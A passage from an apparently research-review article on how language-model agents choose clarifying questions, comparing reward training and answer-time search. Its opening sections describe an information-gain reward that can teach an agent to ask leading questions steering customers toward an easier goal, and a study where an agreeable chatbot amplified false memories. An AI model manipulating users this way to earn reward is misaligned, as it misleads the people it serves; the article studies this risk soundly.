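| Neutral question | 50% of conversations, 0.90 each | 50% of conversations, 0.40 each | 0.65 |
| Leading question | 90% of conversations, 0.85 each | 10% of conversations, 0.35 each | 0.80 |

The leading question lowers the agent's reward for both exchanges and refunds, but the average reward rises because more conversations end up with the easier goal. Training on these rewards alone would reinforce asking the leading question.

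Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. For clarifying questions, one could score the agent against what the same customer would have said to a neutral question. This is easy with a simulated customer, because the program can restart the conversation, but much harder with a person, who would already have heard the first question. A company could ask a random sample of customers a neutral question before the agent speaks to them, and use only those conversations for training.

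### Whether training has produced leading questions

None of the training studies discussed so far counted leading questions, so they don't show whether an information reward makes models ask more of them. Kong and colleagues' audit could not have identified leading questions, because "Your order number is 7449508, right?" asks for an item on the list and would count as targeted. RegretBench's program would also accept "Do you mean Salt Lake City?" because the question asks about a detail that distinguishes the meanings.

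The published examples include a few leading questions. Li and colleagues print three questions that their trained model asked about ordinary trivia. Two are open, including "Which episode are you asking about?" The third asks whether the user means the American gangster due for release from Alcatraz in November 1939, which invites the user to confirm the model's reading. Deng and colleagues' sneaker example also includes a leading question, which asks the customer to confirm the exchange, but the suggestion was correct. Neither example shows that training made such questions more common.

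One of Kong and colleagues' five training environments rewards the model for persuading a simulated user to adopt a given position, while another rewards it for finding out what a traveller wants. A model could carry the habit of persuading from the first into the second. Kong and colleagues say the simulated users in this set of environments are designed to resist persuasion, which should reduce the reward for leading questions, but they do not report how often those users are persuaded anyway.

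### How readily simulated users give way

The reward for a leading question depends largely on how often users agree with it, so it matters whether simulated users agree as often as people do. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated users were more polite than people, using words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2 percent of their turns, compared with 19.9 percent for people. But polite users can still disagree. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) argues that simulators' main fault is that they cannot represent customers who gradually lose interest, rather than that they are too nice in general.

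Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, measured something closer to agreement. Huang searched WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and selected those in which the assistant challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Language models then wrote the user's next message, and another model judged whether each message, real or simulated, pushed back.

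| Who wrote the reply | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Most of the simulated users objected more often than people did. GPT-6 Luna did not distinguish between an assistant that agreed with it and one that disagreed, and reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed its position, GPT-6 Luna objected 16 percent of the time if the position was correct and 58 percent if it was wrong, compared with 7 and 12 percent for people. Although it was supposed to be playing the user, it corrected the user's own claim ten times in 20 such conversations, which no real user did.

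These are replies to opinions and factual claims, not to guesses about what someone wants, and the Claude results come from only about 200 conversations. Huang also did not assign the assistant's behaviour at random, so the conversations with challenges may have differed in other ways. But the pattern suggests a problem for training. A simulated customer whose instructions state its goal can check any guess against them and may correct a wrong one almost every time. If so, the leading question belongs in the first row of the earlier table, where it earns the same reward as a neutral one. Likelihood gain would then give the model no reason to avoid leading questions, and the harm would appear only when it talked to people who were more likely to accept a wrong guess.

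If the reward is likelihood gain and the user's goal is fixed, a simulated user who gives in to leading questions too often would be safer for training than one who never does. Researchers could test this by setting how often the simulated user gives in and counting the leading questions that each trained model asks. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) studies the broader question of how the choice of simulated user affects a trained assistant's work with people, and describes itself as the first systematic study of that question.

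### People questioned by chatbots

People sometimes adopt what a question suggests. In a classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer, people who had watched a film of a car accident estimated different speeds depending on whether the question used "hit" or another verb, such as "collided". Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested the effect with chatbots. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery, then asked most of them 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One asked about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

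One group answered the questions in an online form. A second answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. A third talked to a language-model chatbot instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. A control group skipped this step. Everyone then answered questions about the video, and did so again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five false details that people accepted.

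| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The misleading questions alone roughly doubled the number of false memories. Putting them in a scripted chat made no significant difference. The agreeable chatbot had a larger effect, and its users were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. When someone confirmed the false detail about the camera, this chatbot told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

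Chan and colleagues told the chatbot to behave this way, so their experiment does not show that a clarifying assistant would do the same. But assistants often acknowledge an answer before they continue. A reply like "Great, I'll set up your exchange" also confirms a detail that the customer may have accepted without much thought, which makes any mistake less likely to be noticed in the next turn.

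The percentages also can't be used as agreement rates for the shoe example, because Chan and colleagues measured what people remembered about a stranger's robbery, and most people know more about what they want to buy than about a video they saw once. But preferences can also be less settled than memories. The video shows how the robbers arrived, whatever the witnesses come to believe. A customer who has not decided between an exchange and a refund may really come to want the exchange because the agent suggested it. The training program then has no goal from before the question to score against.

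## Searching for a good question at answer time versus training the model to ask

A program can also use information gain without changing the model's weights, by computing it during the conversation. Suppose an airline customer with eight bookings wants to change one of them. Before replying, the program has a language model propose several questions and predict the customer's answer to each one for each booking. "Is it in June?" would get a "yes" for four bookings and "Is it the flight to Oslo?" for only one, so their expected gains are 1 bit and 0.54 bits. The program asks about June, removes the bookings that don't fit the reply, and repeats the process with those that remain.

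### A tree of imagined conversations

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, extended this procedure to look several questions ahead. (They are not the Hu and colleagues who rewarded searches for documents.) The program keeps a possibility set, such as the diseases a patient might have. For each proposed question, a language model divides the set into the possibilities that would lead to a "yes" and those that would lead to a "no". It then proposes further questions for each group and repeats the process, producing a tree of imagined conversations. If it proposes three questions at each point and looks three steps ahead, the full tree used to choose one question contains 3 + 18 + 108 = 129 questions.

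If a share p of the set would lead to a "yes", the question scores

$$\frac{-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)}{1+|2p-1|/\lambda}$$

The numerator is the expected gain, and the denominator lowers the score of uneven splits. With λ = 0.4, the question about Oslo scores 0.19 instead of 0.54. This adjustment made little difference in a test with GPT-3.5 on five sets of tasks. It raised success by at most 2.8 points over the plain expected gain and lowered it slightly on one set.

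The program adds up the scores along each path and averages over the imagined replies and follow-up questions. Averaging over follow-ups underrates questions that gain little themselves but make a good follow-up possible. Suppose one opening question gains nothing and has three possible follow-ups, one that gains 1 bit and two that gain nothing. Another opening question gains 0.3 bits, and each of its follow-ups gains another 0.3. The first is better because the program can choose the good follow-up and gain 1 bit in total, compared with 0.6 for the second. But averaging scores the first at only 0.33 bits. Even so, when Hu and colleagues used the best follow-up's score instead of the average, GPT-4 did worse on four sets of tasks and equally well on the fifth, possibly because the highest of several rough estimates tends to be too high.

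Looking only one question ahead worked well in their tests, and success rose gradually as the search looked up to three questions ahead. Kriz and colleagues measured the benefit of looking ahead in animal games simulated with GPT-5. When they chose the first question for its gain over two questions, an average of 25.8 animals remained after two, compared with 28.0 when they chose it for its immediate gain. For three questions, the averages were 18.0 and 20.3. This reduction is useful, but it requires a much larger tree.

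The table compares GPT-4's success rates under ordinary prompting and the tree search, with and without the complete list of possibilities.

| Task | Prompting, no list | Search, no list | Prompting, with list | Search, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing common things | 48.6% | 55.3% | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| Guessing from a larger set of objects | 16.5% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2% | 49.1% | 91.3% | 97.0% |
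| Diagnosis, 15 diseases | 45.7% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 88.0% |
| Troubleshooting, 153 faults | 38.4% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 67.3% |

Search helped in every row, by an average of 14.5 points when the model was given the list of possibilities and 10 points when it had to think of them itself. The list matters about as much as the search, since searching without it usually did no better than plain prompting with it. The headline improvement in *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, an average of 38.1 percent across five models, is relative, so a rise from 20 to 30 percent would count as 50 percent.

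Search used a lot of computation. To use a comparable amount, a simpler method had to write 33 candidate questions before each one it asked. Cutting off unpromising branches of the search roughly halved the number of tokens but lowered GPT-4's success rate at troubleshooting from 67.3 to 63.2 percent.

The method is also fragile because it removes possibilities permanently. A patient without a fever may still have COVID-19, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, but the program may delete that possibility. A single wrong reply can also delete the true answer. GPT-4, which simulated the user, answered about 94 percent of the questions accurately in the guessing games. If its mistakes were independent, it would get ten replies in a row right only about half the time.

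### Reusing earlier conversations

Building a new tree for each conversation repeats much of the same work, because many customers have similar problems. *Feedback-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Information Seeking in Goal-Oriented Conversations* keeps one tree for a whole set of tasks and extends it only where necessary. Before each question, the program makes ten passes through the tree. On each pass it chooses a branch, adds new questions if there are none, follows a random path for up to three steps, and updates the scores along the way. It chooses the branch with the highest value of

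$$\frac{R}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N}} + B$$

Here R is a question's total reward so far and N is the number of times the program has tried it. The second term favours questions the program has rarely tried. B is a bonus for questions that led to success with similar problems, which the program finds by comparing embeddings of the users' opening descriptions. After each success, the program raises the bonus of every question along the path, with larger increases for earlier questions.

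With GPT-4o, the method had the following results on the troubleshooting task. The last column counts only the model calls that generate questions.

| Method | Success | Calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 43.8% | – |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 59.5% | 41.9 |
| Shared tree, no bonus | 74.5% | 4.1 |
| Shared tree with bonus | 72.5% | 2.9 |

Most of the improvement here came from the shared tree. The bonus lowered success slightly in this test but raised it in the other eight comparisons, by 1 to 13 points. The bonus affects the choice of question indirectly, by steering which branches the program explores. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information reward, which doesn't include the bonus.

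The savings depend on how often the same problems recur. In one medical test, the method needed only 0.03 calls per conversation, or about three calls for all 104 patients. But those patients had only five diseases, so a small tree soon covered every case. Successful conversations were also longer than with Uncertainty of Thoughts, at 10.4 turns instead of 8.1 in the troubleshooting test, so the method saved computation but took more of the user's time. With the bonus, the choice of question depends on earlier users' conversations as well as on search. The bonus is based only on successes, so a question that often leads to failure receives no penalty.

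### Sampling possible solutions

Because most requests don't come with a list of possible meanings, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* has the model write 20 possible solutions that fit the request, then five candidate questions. The model answers every question for every solution, 100 imagined answers in all, and the program asks the user the question that divides the solutions most evenly. Later in the conversation, checking new solutions against the user's earlier answers takes more model calls.

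The method treats all the sampled solutions as equally likely. In a ten-question animal game, this worked better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities. A model may be far more likely to generate dogs and cats than okapis, so weighting by its probabilities can make the question "Is it a common pet?" look more informative than it is. Equal weighting depends on a varied sample. With ten sampled animals, asking for a "diverse, and representative" set in the prompt raised the average information measured for a fixed collection of questions from 0.46 to 0.57, but it made little difference with 30 animals.

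In programming, the imagined answers can be exact. If a user asks for a function without saying how it should treat an empty list, the model can write several versions of the function. A "question" is a test case, and running each version on it gives that version's answer. The user either says whether a proposed result is correct or gives the correct result. On 48 programming tasks, choosing the most informative of five test cases led to more accurate programs than using the first one the model generated. Asking for the result was more informative than asking for a yes or no, but it is more work for the user.

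Search had a smaller advantage with GPT-4o-mini than with the older GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and current ones may already ask good questions without search.

### Keeping the hypotheses consistent with earlier answers

A language model can forget what the user has already said. If the user has ruled out mammals, it may still suggest a bat, and then waste a question on telling bats from birds. The method of Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, is built around preventing this. At each turn it works as follows:

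1. The model writes a varied batch of hypotheses about what the user has in mind.
2. It estimates how probable each of the user's earlier answers would be if a given hypothesis were true. The program drops the hypothesis if any of those probabilities is too low. Hypotheses from the previous turn stay on the list if they fit the latest answer, which saves calls.
3. The program treats the remaining hypotheses as equally likely, and the model proposes several questions.
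4. For each question and hypothesis, the model gives the probability of each possible answer. The program computes the expected gain and asks the best question.

With M questions and N hypotheses, the last step needs M × N predictions in addition to the consistency checks. Like *CLARINET*, and unlike the two tree searches, this step subtracts the uncertainty that would remain about an answer if the hypothesis were true, so questions with unpredictable but irrelevant answers score close to zero.

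Choudhury and colleagues tested the method in Twenty Questions with 100 targets in each category. The standard error of each result is at most 5 points.

| Method | GPT-4o, animals | GPT-4o, things | Llama-3.1-8B, animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 45% | 34% | 8% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 40% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| BED-LLM without consistency checks | 25% | 19% | 25% |
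| BED-LLM, but the model picks the question | 70% | 42% | 16% |

Across six models and three categories, BED-LLM's success rate averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than that of prompting. Without the consistency checks, GPT-4o did worse than with no search, because the program chose questions to separate hypotheses the user had already ruled out. The checks probably also improve the final guess, which comes from the same filtered beliefs. The even-split method uses the same filter, so comparing BED-LLM with it gives a better estimate of what the full calculation of expected gain adds. For GPT-4o, the difference is 10 percentage points on animals and 24 on things.

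The advantage remained when a different model answered the questions. In a harder test, the program asked simulated users five multiple-choice questions about their taste in films and then recommended ten films. The improvement over prompting was smaller in this test, and was clearest when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. A user's taste in films is harder to state as a hypothesis than an animal is, and several descriptions of it may be partly right.

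### Turning search results into training data

Searching in advance can also produce examples that teach a model which questions to ask. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) sampled several questions at each point in a game of Twenty Questions, computed their expected gain, and kept sampling until they found the best possible one. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the more informative question. With eight candidates left, for example, the training data could pair a question that splits them 4/4 with one that splits them 1/7.

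Ranking the questions discards how far apart their scores are. A 4/4 question gains only 0.05 bits more than a 3/5 question but 0.46 bits more than a 1/7 question, and ordinary DPO treats both pairs alike. But the training data can be checked before training, and the scores cannot change as the model learns.

CLAIM, Yang and colleagues' method, measures disagreement between several models' answers and uses a longer procedure for everyday requests. It provisionally marks a request as needing clarification if the entropy of the answers is at least 0.45. With five models, a single dissenting answer would be enough to reach that threshold, even if it was a mistake. A reasoning model therefore judges separately whether the request lacks important information, and another model decides if that judgment conflicts with the entropy result.

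Several models first answer each unclear request, and a model writes several questions about different missing details, such as the location or the budget. A simulated user answers each question, the original models answer the request again after each reply, and the program keeps the question that most reduced their disagreement. With five models and four questions, this takes 5 answers before the questions and 20 after them, plus the simulated replies and the judgements. Yang and colleagues then train one model on the results, first by imitation and then with GRPO. The trained model needs a single call to decide whether to answer or ask and to write the reply.

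Training the model to ask shifts the computation for the search from answer time to training, but the search can still make errors there. CLAIM scores each question by one simulated reply, so a poor question can score well because the reply happened to be detailed. Like any reward for lower entropy, it also favours a question that makes the models converge on the wrong intent.

### A direct comparison

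Kriz and colleagues compared BED-LLM with AR-BED, their method of training a model on expected gain, using Gemma-4-E4B to ask the questions in both. A game took 2,376 seconds with BED-LLM and 38.9 seconds with the trained model. If a game lasts all twenty questions, that is about two minutes per question versus two seconds.

The trained model, which solved 43.3 percent of its animal games, did better than BED-LLM in most categories. BED-LLM did only a little better than untrained Gemma with reasoning before each question, and in some categories it did worse than untrained Gemma without reasoning.

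Training took about 3.3 hours (250 steps at 47.3 seconds each), and the faster model saves that much time in about five games. This comparison leaves out preparing the example games and the price of GPT-5, which estimated the likely answers during training.

GPT-5's role also makes the comparison uneven. Kriz and colleagues used GPT-5's knowledge of animals to train their model, while BED-LLM relied on Gemma's own limited predictions. The result shows that searching with a weak model's estimates can be slow and ineffective, but not that training beats search when both have equally good estimates. A fairer test would let GPT-5 predict the answers for BED-LLM too, though that would make each game more expensive.

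These results differ greatly from BED-LLM's own, in which even Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on animals rose from 8 to 63 percent. Scoring may explain part of the difference. Choudhury and colleagues asked for the model's best guess after each turn without counting it as a question, whereas Kriz and colleagues counted a game as solved only if the model named the target in one of its twenty questions. The two studies also used different targets and simulated players.

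#### Training on the model's own estimates

The comparison also included ASIG, from *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. Like BED-LLM, ASIG takes the hypotheses and answer probabilities from the model that asks the questions, but it uses them to compute a training reward. Each training step took 136.3 seconds, nearly three times as long as with AR-BED, which can store and reuse GPT-5's estimates.

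ASIG did no better than untrained Gemma when neither reasoned before asking. Reasoning during the test helped ASIG considerably, but it still trailed AR-BED on animals, plants and countries and only matched it on celebrities. Kriz and colleagues ran ASIG without its reward for correct guesses to compare the information rewards alone, so these results may understate what the full method can do.

AR-BED differs from ASIG in using outside estimates and in training the model's reasoning. A version of AR-BED without reasoning still improved on untrained Gemma in every category except plants, whereas ASIG without reasoning showed no improvement. The outside estimates therefore seem to help even without reasoning, and reasoning adds to their benefit.

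### Choosing between them

The strongest argument for search is that it doesn't train the model to exploit a flawed reward. A developer can also inspect each decision by reading the hypotheses, the imagined answers and the computed gains. If the agent asked an airline customer a strange question, the record might show that it had left half the bookings off its list of hypotheses. A trained model's written reasoning may partly explain why it asked a question, but it doesn't include these calculations.

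Search can still favour bad questions, because picking the question with the highest estimated value tends to pick one that was overestimated. Suppose five questions each have a true value of 0.5 bits, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The winner will appear to be worth about 0.62 bits on average. Random errors do little harm when the questions are equally good, but systematic errors can. If the model assumes that customers always answer truthfully, "You'd like an exchange, right?" looks as informative as a neutral question. A search with fixed weights will make this mistake with every customer, however many give in to the suggestion. Training on likelihood gain could correct it if the simulated users give in as real people do.

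Training works less well than search when the options change. Kriz and colleagues' model learned poor questions when its list contained only mammals, and a shop assistant trained on last year's products may likewise ask about differences that no longer matter. With search, the shop can update the product list and the next question will reflect the change. Search also works with a commercial model whose weights the developer cannot change, at least if the method needs only written answers, not token probabilities.

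Both approaches need a way to decide when to ask. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* includes a penalty for each question in its formula but keeps it constant in the experiments, and does not settle how to recognise an ambiguous request or when to stop asking. A search could compare the value of the best question with how much it would bother the user. A trained model can learn the decision from examples, as CLAIM's model does, or from rewards.

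Search therefore suits conversations that are rare or important enough to justify a wait, those where the possibilities change often, and those where a program can compute the imagined answers, as in software. *Active Task Disambiguation* argues that it is worth using more computation to save a user's time. That holds when a question prevents an hour of misdirected work, but not when a customer has to wait two minutes for a question about shoe size. Training suits large numbers of similar conversations that need quick replies, as long as the simulated users and their goals resemble the real ones.

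Training and search can also work together during a conversation, since a search can only choose among the questions that the model proposes. If an untrained model has a 20 percent chance of proposing a good question each time, five independent proposals will include at least one good question 67 percent of the time. If training raises the chance to 60 percent, two proposals will include at least one 84 percent of the time, with less than half as many imagined answers to compute. Choudhury and colleagues expect better-trained models to complement their search in this way, but Kriz and colleagues did not try using their trained model to propose questions for BED-LLM.
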